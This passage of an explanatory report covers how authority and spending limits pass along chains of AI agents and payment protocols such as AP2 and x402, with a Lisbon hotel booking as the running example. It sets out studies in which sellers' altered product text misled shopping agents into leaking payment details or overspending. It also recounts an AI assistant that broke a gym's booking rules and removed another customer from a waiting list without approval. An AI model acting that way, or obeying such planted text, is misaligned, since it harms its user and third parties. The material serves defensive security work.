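- **Scope(2), the hotel's agent:** charge at most €280 for one room at this hotel on those dates.

A charge of €320 is outside Scope(0), so it is outside every later scope too. The hotel must check the charge against the scope passed down the chain, because checking it against the travel company's account would reintroduce the confused deputy problem.

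The rule does not limit the total. If the travel company's agent lets two hotels charge €300 each, both permissions satisfy the rule but the traveller could pay €600, so somebody has to keep a running total.

Software must also be able to compare one scope with the next. It can do that with a price or a list of hotels, but not with "somewhere nice near the centre". South and colleagues conclude that permissions in plain language are too ambiguous to enforce on their own. They propose that a language model turn the user's sentence into structured rules, which the user then corrects and approves, but they leave open how accurate the model's translation would be. Rules about resources, such as which accounts or files an agent may open, are the most reliable because ordinary software can enforce them even after someone has tricked the agent.

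### Asking a server for a narrower token

Several OAuth extensions provide part of what the chain needs. Rich Authorization Requests, a standard from 2023, replaces a broad scope with a structured description. Instead of "make bookings", the traveller's agent could request permission for one booking in Lisbon for at most €300, and she would see those terms on the approval screen. The hotel's software has to be able to process the fields, so the industry would need to agree on them.

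With token exchange, a standard from 2020, an agent presents its token to an authorisation server and receives a new one for the next service. The server can give the new token narrower permissions. It can also name both the user and the agent acting for her in the token, so that the agent no longer appears to be the user.

Under the standard, the server can list earlier agents in the new token, but services are to treat that list as information only and base their decisions on the user and the current agent. Prakash (2026), who proposes a rival system in *AIP*, therefore goes too far in objecting that the token contains no record of the earlier chain. Prakash's stronger objection is that only the server can narrow the token, and companies with no agreement between them may not share a server they both trust.

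Transaction tokens solve a smaller problem because they are for use inside one company or group of systems, while the traveller's request has to cross between companies. When a request enters a company's network, the company issues a short-lived token that goes with it from one internal service to the next and preserves the original user's identity. A draft version for agents adds fields for the agent and its principal. According to Prakash, each service receives the same authority as the one before it, so authority neither grows nor shrinks.

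### Tokens that any holder can narrow

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. Google researchers and their colleagues introduced the design in 2014. It relies on a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The hotel chain starts with a secret K and computes

T₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)

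It gives the identifier and T₀ to the traveller's agent. To add the restriction "at most €300", the agent computes

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "at most €300")

and passes on the identifier, the restriction and T₁, but keeps T₀. The travel company can add further restrictions in the same way. It cannot remove the €300 limit, because it would need T₀ and cannot work backwards from T₁. The hotel chain knows K, so it can recompute the whole series and check that the booking meets every restriction.

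Anyone who checks a macaroon needs K, and anyone with K can create a new macaroon with no restrictions. That is fine if the hotel chain issues the macaroons and is the only one to check them, but risky if five companies need to check them.

Biscuit, a later token format, uses digital signatures instead. Each holder can add a signed block of restrictions, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the token without being able to forge one. Biscuit does not specify how to find out who owns the key or how to send the token over MCP or A2A.

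Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds both. The person or system that starts the chain signs an opening block that sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations, normally three. Each agent that delegates adds a block that names the next agent, states the purpose and narrows the permissions. In Prakash's example, a user allows an orchestrating agent to search and send email with a budget of $5. The orchestrating agent then allows a specialist agent only to search, with a budget of $1. The service that receives the request checks every signature and restriction.

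In a test with a commercial language model, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a two-agent task that took 2.7 seconds. It also rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried. These were six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times, so the result is better evidence that the software behaves consistently than that it can withstand a wide range of threats. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The other two broke rules that AIP itself introduced, a limit on delegations and a requirement to state a purpose.

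AIP caps spending for each token but does not add it up across tokens, so the traveller could still pay for two rooms. The hotel also has to get the first signer's public key from the signer's web domain. An attacker who took over that domain could publish a new key and sign the domain's identity document with it. Prakash argues that the document's signature would expose a forgery, but a hotel that had never seen the old key would have nothing to compare the new one with.

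### Signed delegation and controlled contact

South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, the login standard that extends OAuth. The user logs in to an OpenID Provider, such as the company that runs her email account, and registers her agent there. The agent carries three tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token that states the agent's limits and an expiry time. The delegation token contains fingerprints of the other two, so nobody can reuse it with a different agent. The hotel can check all three if it trusts the provider.

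This works best for the link between a person and her first agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a separate proposal, extends the idea to longer chains. It requires services to validate the entire chain and check that no agent passes on more permission than it has.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let users control who may contact their agents. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users, agents and contact policies. To reach the hotel's agent, the travel company's agent asks the Provider, which checks the hotel's policy and hands over a one-time key. The two agents use that key to set up a shared secret, and the hotel's agent issues an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. They then communicate directly until the token runs out.

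SAGA therefore protects the hotel from unwanted callers but does not pass on the traveller's €300 limit. It also depends on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports that a version built to withstand a partly compromised Provider handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests as the original. Monitoring kept 95% of the original capacity and auditing kept 85%, but both offered weaker protection.

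| Mechanism | What the service checks | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | The request fits the detailed terms that the user approved | The authorisation server |
| Token exchange | The token names the user, the current agent and the permissions | The server that made each exchange |
| Transaction token | The request still belongs to the original user | The company's own token service |
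| Macaroon | The request meets every restriction added so far | Everyone who holds the secret key |
| Biscuit and AIP | All signatures are valid and no step widened the permissions | Whoever signed the first block, and the source of that signer's public key |
| South and colleagues' tokens | The user signed this delegation to this agent | The OpenID Provider |
| SAGA | The caller has a current token from the agent it is contacting | The Provider |

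### The Norwegian experiment

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tested how authority travels along an A2A chain. They built a medical reimbursement system with four parties and invented data. A Reimbursement Client starts a claim. A Patient Agent writes the authorisation, which sets the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action. A Hospital Agent validates the claim, and an Insurance Agent decides whether to pay.

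The insurer's direct caller is the hospital, but the authority comes from the patient's side. Donno and colleagues therefore kept evidence about the caller separate from evidence about the authorisation, and added protection in stages:

| Configuration | What it adds | Median security delay | Message data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing beyond A2A and the application | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed statement from the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
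| C2 | A sealed record of the authorisation, the chain of parties and the expiry time, which works only once | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A new signature on every request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

They then tried 15 hostile conditions, including impersonating the sender, altering the request, changing each of the five terms of the authorisation, adding an unauthorised party, sending the claim to a different destination, and reusing old or expired material. The system rejected 14.

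The one it accepted broke the attenuation rule. The researchers added the power to approve reimbursements to the permissions that the Patient Agent had passed to the Hospital Agent. The software checked that the right parties appeared in the right order, but never compared one party's permissions with the next party's. The researchers tested this check in isolation. In the complete system, an outsider would have needed the key that sealed the record to make the same change.

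Repeating five of the attacks 100 times each produced 500 rejections, and all 400 legitimate runs succeeded. Donno and colleagues point out that these repetitions do not estimate how often the system would catch other attacks. The experiment also ran on one computer with a fixed chain of parties. The median delay was 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time, and one run in twenty took longer than 13.2 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the one or two seconds that each call to a language model took in Prakash's test, so computing time is not a good reason to leave these checks out.

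### How €120 became €9,000

In a separate test, Donno and colleagues examined what a dishonest member of the chain could do. The parties that created or checked the sealed record all used the same secret key. The researchers gave the Hospital Agent this key and its own signing key, and started with an authorisation for at most €120. The Hospital Agent changed the maximum to €9,000, sealed the altered record with the shared key and signed the request as itself. The request passed every check, including the insurer's.

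Every party in the chain holds the shared key, so a valid signature proves that one of them signed the permission, but not which one, or whether someone changed its terms and signed it again. Macaroons have the same weakness when several companies hold the secret.

If the originator, the Patient Agent, instead signed the authorisation with its own secret key, the Hospital Agent could still write €9,000, but the signature would no longer match and the insurer would reject the claim. To pass on a smaller permission, the hospital could attach its own signed statement, and the insurer would apply both. Payment mandates similarly use signatures to record what a user has allowed an agent to buy.

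The hospital could still claim €120 for a treatment it never gave. The signature also wouldn't prove that the patient had agreed to anything, because in this experiment an agent wrote the authorisation. If someone misled the Patient Agent into writing €9,000 into the authorisation, its signature would still be valid.

### Taking permission back

The simplest way to end a permission is to let it expire. AIP recommends tokens that last less than an hour, and its first version has no working system for cancelling one sooner. An agent that searches for rooms all day needs to keep getting new tokens, and a stolen token may still work for most of an hour.

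Cancelling a permission early gets complicated when agents share helpers. Suppose the traveller's agent hires one agent for the hotel and another for the flight, and both hire the same airport transfer agent. If she cancels the flight, a system that cuts off everyone below the flight agent also cuts off the transfer agent, although the hotel agent still has a valid arrangement with it. A cancellation can also reach too few agents. If the travel company cancels a permission only in its own records, the hotel's agent, which belongs to another company, can still use it to charge her.

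Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. They draw the agents as points and each delegation as an arrow, so that an agent has authority if a path of arrows leads to it from the original source. If G is the whole network and e is the delegation that someone withdraws, the agents that should lose authority are:

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

These are the agents that the source could reach before the withdrawal but not after it. The transfer agent stays because the path through the hotel agent survives. If the traveller cancels both bookings at once, the system has to remove both arrows before it looks for paths. If it checks each cancellation separately, it finds the other path still open each time, and the transfer agent keeps its authority. In randomly generated networks, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

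Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from workflows they ran in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Cutting off every agent downstream was right in 35.7% of cases. Cancelling only within one company's systems was right in 49% and failed in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed a company boundary. VERA was right every time, but the researchers used VERA's own definition to judge the answers. The other methods' errors are more informative, though the researchers designed the workflows, so the percentages do not show how often real systems fail.

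VERA assumes that any one valid path is enough, so a company that requires two managers to approve a payment would need a different formula. Services must know the participating companies' public keys in advance and rely on a signed list of all the agents with authority. VERA can't resolve contradictory records signed by the same company, and it relies on another system to deliver cancellation notices.

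If a revocation is delivered slowly, the agent can keep acting in the meantime. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for the agent's request rate multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delivery delay. An agent that makes two requests a minute, with a 30-minute token and a five-minute delay, could make 70 requests after its permission should have ended. Zhou and Zhang (2026) also note in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a message may already be waiting to go out when someone withdraws approval for it, and that an agent may keep a copy of data it can no longer open. Services therefore need to check permission again when an action takes effect.

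### Permissions that start too broad

Attenuation limits every later agent to the permissions the first agent received. If the traveller gives her agent full access to her bank account, every agent after it can also have full access without breaking this rule.

The Five Eyes agencies regard excessive permissions as a central risk in guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. Their examples include a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Some organisations check an agent's permissions only when they first install or start it. An attacker who later takes over a connected component can then exploit permissions that nobody has reviewed since.

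The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would work, or whether the task is worth doing at all. Their risk scenarios are hypothetical, so the guidance is based more on the judgement of experienced security agencies than on past failures. Taken literally, it would exclude many of the purchases and business processes that companies are now building agents to handle.

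The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report of such a case from August, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. Without its user's explicit approval, the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo that change. If the booking system had limited the assistant to its user's own reservations, the other customer would have kept their place whatever the assistant tried to do.

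### Why asking every time does not work

A company could have its agents ask a person before every important action. South's white paper describes a standard for this, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent sends a request through the authorisation server, and the proposed action appears on the user's phone, so she doesn't have to be at her computer. The agent can do other work until she answers, and the server records her decision.

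Too many requests, however, lead people to approve them by reflex. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue", though they give no figures for agents. In an older study of phones, *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. An agent that works all day could ask for approval far more often than people install apps. After fifty harmless requests, the traveller may approve the fifty-first without noticing that the hotel is in Porto.

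South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine actions and asking the user only about unusual or sensitive ones. Somebody still has to decide which actions are sensitive, and a serious action mistakenly classed as routine can go through without a question. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems designed to ask less often. One has the agent choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. Another, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining decisions to an assistant that can consult her. Janus saves time but may rely on a guess about what she would have wanted.

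For the Lisbon booking, the agent can mostly use the €300 limit to decide when to ask the user. It can book a room at €280 without asking, but it has to ask about one at €320. Because she seldom gets such questions, she has more reason to read this one. She also needs to know that the hotel will charge what she sees on the screen, since a confused or compromised agent could describe one purchase and make another. Zhou and Zhang cite SUDP, a system that addresses this by keeping the credentials in a separate program, away from the agent. That program ties the user's approval to a standard description of the action and carries out only the action that matches.

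## How do payment systems check that a user approved what an agent buys?

The traveller's €300 limit matters most when somebody charges her card. Her bank has a second or two to decide whether to release the money, and may have to decide again months later if she says she never agreed to the purchase. For online purchases, most of the evidence for both decisions used to come from a checkout page.

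### What a click used to prove

A person who books a room online sees the hotel, the dates and the total, and clicks "buy". The seller keeps a record of the order. Her bank may ask her to confirm the payment in its app, and fraud software compares her device and location with her usual ones. None of these is conclusive alone, but together they are reasonable evidence that she was present and knew what she was paying for.

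An agent may make a purchase hours after the user's last instruction, through an interface with no web page and from a data centre the user doesn't know. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists what sellers and banks can then no longer tell: whether the user authorised the agent to make that particular purchase, whether the request reflects what the user wanted, and who is responsible for a mistake. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, points out that accountability is just as necessary as before. Fraud teams, dispute handlers and regulators still have to find out what the user authorised and whether the agent kept to it.

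Consumers are also wary of letting agents pay. In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment. Still, Meta says that purchases through its Muse agent average more than $200, according to Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026).

### Two signatures for one room

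The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, replaces the user's click to approve a purchase with signed records called mandates. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. That month Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, as PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reported. A group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now developing standards from it.

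AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase by one shopping agent from one merchant. It leaves out the case in which a shopping agent passes its mandate to another agent. The Lisbon booking therefore fits best if the travel company is the merchant and sells the room to the traveller's agent, with the hotel as its supplier. If she is at her phone, the purchase goes like this:

1. Her agent settles on a room at €280. The travel company writes up the order, known as the checkout, and signs it.
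2. The agent asks her digital wallet which cards she can use and picks one.
3. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate approves this order. The Payment Mandate approves a payment of €280 to this company with this card. Both contain a fingerprint computed from the signed checkout.
4. A confirmation screen shows her the contents. She approves with a face scan, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
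5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to her wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase. The wallet may involve the card network at this point.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the travel company. The company compares the mandate with the order it signed, then asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
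7. The travel company and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the travel company raised the price to €320 after step 4, the order would have a new fingerprint and the mandates would no longer match it. AP2 calls the confirmation screen a "trusted surface" and does not allow a language model to run it. The agent can draft what she signs, but ordinary software has to show it to her.

### Approving a purchase in advance

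Suppose instead that she goes to bed before her agent has found a room. She can first sign "open" mandates, which state limits rather than a finished order. They also contain her agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends giving them the shortest expiry time that will let the agent finish. When the agent finds the room, it signs "closed" mandates for the €280 order with its own key and sends both sets. The wallet checks the payment against her limits, and the travel company checks the order. If the seller is unsure what she wanted, it can return an error that requires her to approve the final order herself.

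This is attenuation applied to shopping, and it works only for limits that software can check. The standard limits cover the amount, the permitted sellers, the acceptable products, the card, the payment date and, for repeat purchases, the frequency and total budget. None of them describes a city or the dates of a stay. To enforce "in Lisbon", somebody would have to list acceptable rooms by product number or define a new kind of limit, which AP2 permits. Even a price limit can go wrong, because the documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents but gives it as 100.50 in one example.

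Mandates also protect a purchase only where both sides use them. AP2 is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* states that the mandate feature is active only when the business and the agent's platform both declare support for it.

### What the seller and the bank can prove later

If the traveller disputes the charge, the travel company can produce the Checkout Mandate and its receipt. The wallet, the card network and the payment processor can produce the Payment Mandate and its receipt. The shared fingerprint shows that the two mandates belong to the same order.

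Her bank may see much less. AP2 allows the network to share the Payment Mandate with the bank that issued the card but does not require it. That mandate includes the amount, the payee and the card, but not what she bought. To find that out, the bank would need the Checkout Mandate from the travel company or the agent, and AP2 has not yet defined an automatic way to ask for it. AP2 also leaves record retention and dispute handling to others.

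EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents that could fill this gap. According to PYMNTS, its proposed "Intent Services" would let the companies involved register what a consumer authorised and look it up before, during and after the transaction. Mastercard has contributed a related framework, Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik describes AP2 as the standard for how users give consent and Verifiable Intent as the standard for recording and checking that consent as evidence.

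How much a mandate proves depends on who signed it. In one arrangement AP2 offers, the traveller holds a digital credential from an issuer that the wallet and the seller trust, such as her bank, and her approval triggers a signature from that credential. In the other, the company that provides her agent shows her the approval screen and signs with its own key, so the mandate is the company's statement that she approved. That may be good evidence, but if she says the screen never appeared, the company has a stake in the dispute.

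The records can also fail to name the merchant behind a sale. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of version 0.2, that when a marketplace sells on behalf of smaller merchants, the signed evidence names only the marketplace. In the Lisbon case, the mandates would show a valid contract with the travel company but would not identify the hotel that gave her room away.

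### Paying one cent through x402

Card payments are poorly suited to one-cent purchases because the fee can exceed the price. The x402 protocol is meant for such small purchases. It is named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago but hardly anybody used. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar.

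Suppose the traveller's agent wants a street-noise report for the hotel's neighbourhood, at a price of one US cent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe how such a purchase works in version 1 of the protocol:

1. The agent requests the report from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay.
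3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that transfer. It states the payer, the recipient, the amount, the period for which it is valid and a number that should work only once. The agent repeats its request with this attached.
4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that handles payments for many sellers. The facilitator checks the signature and the terms without moving any money yet.
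5. The server prepares the report.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, pays the network's fee and tells the server the result.
7. The server sends the report.

The order of steps 4 to 7 resembles the way a hotel places a hold on a card at check-in and charges it later, except that the bank backs a hold and doesn't back the facilitator's check. If the agent's wallet is empty by step 6, the server's work goes unpaid. Some servers deliver the goods right after step 4, which is faster but riskier.

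*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes several ways in which payment and delivery can fail to match. A buyer may get access without a final payment, reuse one proof of payment for a second delivery, or pay and receive nothing. A facilitator may also report a transfer as final before the blockchain has confirmed it enough times.

Wang and colleagues found such failures in working payment services. They drew up eight security rules for facilitators and tested 15 of the companies that handle nearly all x402 payments. Every one broke at least one rule. The researchers found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which could let buyers avoid paying, leave paying customers without service, run up the facilitator's network fees or, in fewer cases, steal its funds. They reported the flaws privately, and the companies, including Coinbase, which created x402, adopted fixes.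 The researchers could not tell from past transactions how often anyone had exploited the flaws.

Even when x402 works perfectly, it verifies less than AP2 does. The signature in step 3 shows that whoever controls the wallet's key agreed to pay one cent to this address, but not that a person approved the purchase or set a limit. The wallet's own software has to enforce any limit. Developers can combine the two protocols. In one of AP2's published samples, the user signs open mandates and the agent then pays through x402.

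### How the other protocols compare

OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025 for purchases inside an assistant such as ChatGPT. The buyer confirms the order in the assistant, and the payment processor gives the seller a token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo released in March 2026, uses the same "payment required" exchange as x402 but accepts cards as well as stablecoins. MPP also lets an agent set money aside once and draw on it for many small payments.

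Visa and Mastercard have adapted a system that protects phone payments, in which a token replaces the card number. In their agent versions, the network issues the token for a particular agent and checks purchases against the instructions the cardholder approved. Visa also has a separate layer, the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps a merchant recognise the agent.

| Protocol | What the user or her agent authorises | Who can reverse the payment | Who holds the keys |
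|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A finished order and its payment, or limits for a later purchase | For cards, the seller through a refund or the bank through a chargeback; for stablecoins, only the recipient | The user's wallet or the agent's provider signs her approval; the agent has its own key for purchases in her absence |
| ACP | One order from one seller, up to a set amount | The seller through a refund, or the card's bank through a chargeback | The payment processor keeps the card details and issues the limited token |
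| Visa and Mastercard agent payments | Purchases by one registered agent within the cardholder's instructions | The seller through a refund, or the card's bank through a chargeback | The network keeps the card number; the cardholder's device holds the passkey she approves with |
| MPP | One payment, or a spending cap for a series of small ones | For cards, the seller or the bank; for stablecoins, only the recipient | The payment processor for cards; whoever controls the wallet for stablecoins |
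| x402 | One transfer of a stated amount to a stated address | Only the recipient, by sending the money back | Whoever controls the wallet: the user, the agent's operator or a wallet company |

These protocols overlap, and merchants may have to support several. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns them against waiting for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. Some of the largest payment companies seem to expect the same, and are working together to make the protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

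### Approvals that someone uses twice

Software often retries a request when it receives no answer. If an agent's first payment request went through but the reply was lost, a retry could charge the traveller again with the same valid approval. A thief who finds a mandate in a log file could also reuse it, with the same seller or a different one.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) examined both problems in the first version of AP2. They argued that the protocol checked signatures and expiry times but did not require anyone to reject a mandate that had already been used. They built a checkpoint between agents and sellers that adds two tests. The first computes a fingerprint of the task, agent, seller and permitted action and compares it with the one in the signed mandate, so an approval for the travel company fails at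 another shop. The second records a single-use number from each mandate and rejects the number if it appears again.

In simulations, the checkpoint stopped every attack. A comparison system that checked only signatures and expiry times inevitably stopped none, because it was designed without the two tests. The more useful findings are that each test caught attacks the other missed, and that the added delay was about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

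Version 0.2 of AP2 deals with much of this. A closed mandate is now tied to one order, and a different order produces a different fingerprint. Open mandates still leave a gap, because a limit on each payment again leaves the total uncapped and an agent could sign for two rooms. AP2 prohibits the shopping agent from signing for a second order until it has a receipt that rejects the first, but it only permits, and does not require, wallets, networks and processors to refuse overlapping mandates. The firm duty therefore falls on the shopping agent, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests guarding the agent's key with ordinary software that the language model can't control. This helps if the model is misled, but not if the company running the agent is dishonest.

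Aviv and colleagues rate the reuse of mandates as a medium risk, scoring it 6.3 out of 10 for a single shopping agent and 6.7 for a group of agents, which could all use the same permission at once. The scores come from a formula and the researchers' judgement, because they found no complete public AP2 system to study and built their own.

A firmer remedy is to have someone other than the agent keep the running total. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a system that reserves money against the user's budget before issuing a single-use credential for one exact transaction. With €300 left, two simultaneous requests for €280 each could not both succeed. They describe the design of a product by their own company, ChainIT. The principle is sound and much older than agents, but it requires every payment to pass through whoever keeps the total.

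### Genuine mandates for the wrong purchase

Single-use checks don't help if the traveller's agent picks the wrong room. A mandate reliably records what she signed, but the agent decides what to show her before she signs.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested what a dishonest seller could achieve by changing only its product descriptions. They used the sample shopping agents that come with AP2 and the small Gemini models those agents run on by default. In 90% of trials, the agent fetched another customer's payment details. In 56%, it assembled an order that did not match what the user had been shown. In 73.3%, a single false statement, for instance about stock, led it to choose a more expensive product than it would otherwise have bought. The resulting orders passed AP2's checks.

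The false statement is the hardest of these to defend against, because it contains no instruction for a model to refuse. It worked to some degree on all 17 Google models in the study. It worked on a model from another company only 1.2% of the time, so better resistance is possible, but a shopper cannot find out which kind of model her agent uses. Louck and colleagues also built a defence that compares each order with the listing the agent saw and keeps other customers' payment details out of the agent's reach. This blocked the wrong orders and the leaks without stopping legitimate purchases. It could not block the more expensive product, because that order matched its listing exactly. It could only ask the user to confirm spending that she had not clearly approved.

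AP2's designers assumed that nobody can reliably prevent such manipulation, so the protocol relies on the user's limits to keep the damage small. If a false claim pushes the traveller's agent from a €280 room to one at €295, she loses €15 but stays within her €300 limit. This is a reasonable safeguard as long as the mandate includes the limit. The sample agent for purchases with the user present included no limits, so the user's protection depended entirely on how carefully she read the final screen.

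A seller may also be able to influence the spending limit. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with a user who asked for a camera costing no more than $50. The seller's terms gave a plausible reason for a higher limit, and the shopping agent drafted an open mandate for up to $80. A second agent, meant to catch such differences, let the change through because an update had loosened its instructions. The user approved the mandate, and the seller charged $80, with every signature genuine. They recommend that ordinary software compare the mandate with the limit the user first stated, and that the screen show the exact maximum rather than an expected price.

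Their full analysis lists 48 threats, eight of which they rate as high. Both studies used test systems, so their percentages and ratings do not measure how often shoppers lose money this way. The studies still show that a valid mandate does not prove that the agent understood its user.

### Who pays when a card purchase goes wrong

AP2 supplies evidence for disputes, but card rules and the law determine who bears a loss. Under both, the first question is whether the cardholder authorised the payment.

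If a thief uses the traveller's card, her bank refunds her and can usually recover the money from the seller through a chargeback, the card networks' procedure for reversing a payment. But if the bank had confirmed her identity through 3-D Secure, the system behind many "approve in your app" requests, the networks' rules generally make the bank bear the loss. Sellers therefore have a strong interest in whether a network treats an agent's mandate as equivalent to that confirmation. Chargebacks also cover goods that never arrive or differ from their description. A mandate doesn't protect the seller in those cases, so the traveller could still dispute a booking she had approved if the hotel had no room for her.

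The difficult case is when an agent the user chose does the wrong thing. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that the user connected to her card will often appear to have authority, whatever instructions she gave it privately.

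For debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's loss to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss, and to $500 in many cases where she reports it later. These limits don't cover payments made by someone she gave the card or code to, unless she had already told the bank that this person could no longer use it. Congress wrote this exclusion in 1978 with relatives and employees in mind. A bank could argue that it also applies to the company running a customer's AI agent, and the customer could respond that it doesn't apply because software is not a person.

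European law puts more of the burden on the bank. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank's record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the travel company charged €320 against a signed limit of €300, the mandate would be the traveller's best evidence.

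PSD2 is less suited to purchases made in her absence. For remote payments, it generally requires the bank to link her authentication to a specific amount and payee, and an open mandate may fix neither. Exceptions for seller-initiated payments may cover some of these purchases, though legislators did not write them for software that chooses the seller. PSD2 also gives her eight weeks to claim a refund of a seller-initiated payment if she had not approved the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A €295 charge under a €300 limit would hardly meet the second condition.

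If the agent books a €280 room in Porto and every check succeeds, payment law probably treats the charge as authorised. The user would have to claim against the travel company or the agent's provider under ordinary contract or consumer law. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases would not help, because it excludes hotel stays on specific dates.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a model law from the United Nations trade law commission that covers this kind of mistake. The law makes the user responsible for what an automated system agrees to, unless the other side knew or should have known that the system was acting in a way the user did not intend. The traveller would probably have to keep the Porto room if her agent had just made a mistake, but not if the travel company had deliberately misled it. A model law has no force until a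 country adopts it. In January 2026, a British legal task force opened a consultation on a draft statement about liability for harm caused by AI under English law. The draft also considers how far an AI system resembles a human agent.

An agent may need the shop's permission as well as the customer's. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet shopping agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, reasoning that the customers had allowed the agent in but Amazon had not. An appeals court put the order on hold soon afterwards. The order did not address who pays for a mistaken purchase. If its reasoning survives, a shop would not have to deal with an agent just because it carries a correctly signed mandate.

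### When nobody can reverse the payment

Stablecoin payments bypass the bank that would normally refund the buyer. Wang and colleagues describe an x402 payment as effectively irreversible once it has settled, with no procedure for disputes. The buyer bears the loss unless the seller chooses to refund the payment or a court orders a refund. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a suspicious address, but this does not return them to the buyer.

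Legal protection for stablecoin payments is patchy. In May 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a proposal that would have applied the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's protections to many stablecoin accounts. The federal stablecoin law that followed in July deals mainly with issuers' reserves and the right to exchange tokens for dollars. In the EU, some stablecoins count as electronic money, and since March 2026 the European Banking Authority has expected companies that transfer them for customers to be licensed for payments. A traveller whose wallet company comes under those rules has somebody to complain to, but one who holds the key herself does not.

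None of this matters much for a noise report that costs a cent, and sellers of such things could not afford to handle disputes anyway. It does matter for a €280 room. If the traveller's agent paid for it through x402 under an AP2 mandate, she might be able to prove that the payment broke her limit and still have no way to get the money back. She is safest paying for the room by card and keeping only a few euros in the agent's stablecoin wallet.

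## Why can text from a tool or another agent misdirect an agent whose credentials are valid?

The sellers fooled AP2's sample shopping agents by editing their own product descriptions, without forging anything. The agents then used genuine keys to sign for the wrong purchases. Any agent that reads material its principal didn't write can be misdirected this way, and the traveller's agent reads such material at almost every step of the Lisbon booking.

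### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of text. For the traveller's agent, the sequence contains the rules of the company that runs it, her request for a room, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever those tools and other agents have returned. The agent's software inserts markers that show where each part begins and who supplied it, but the markers are part of the same sequence. The model gives some parts more weight than others only because it learned to in training, which does not guarantee that words from a hotel's web page will affect its next action less than words from the traveller.

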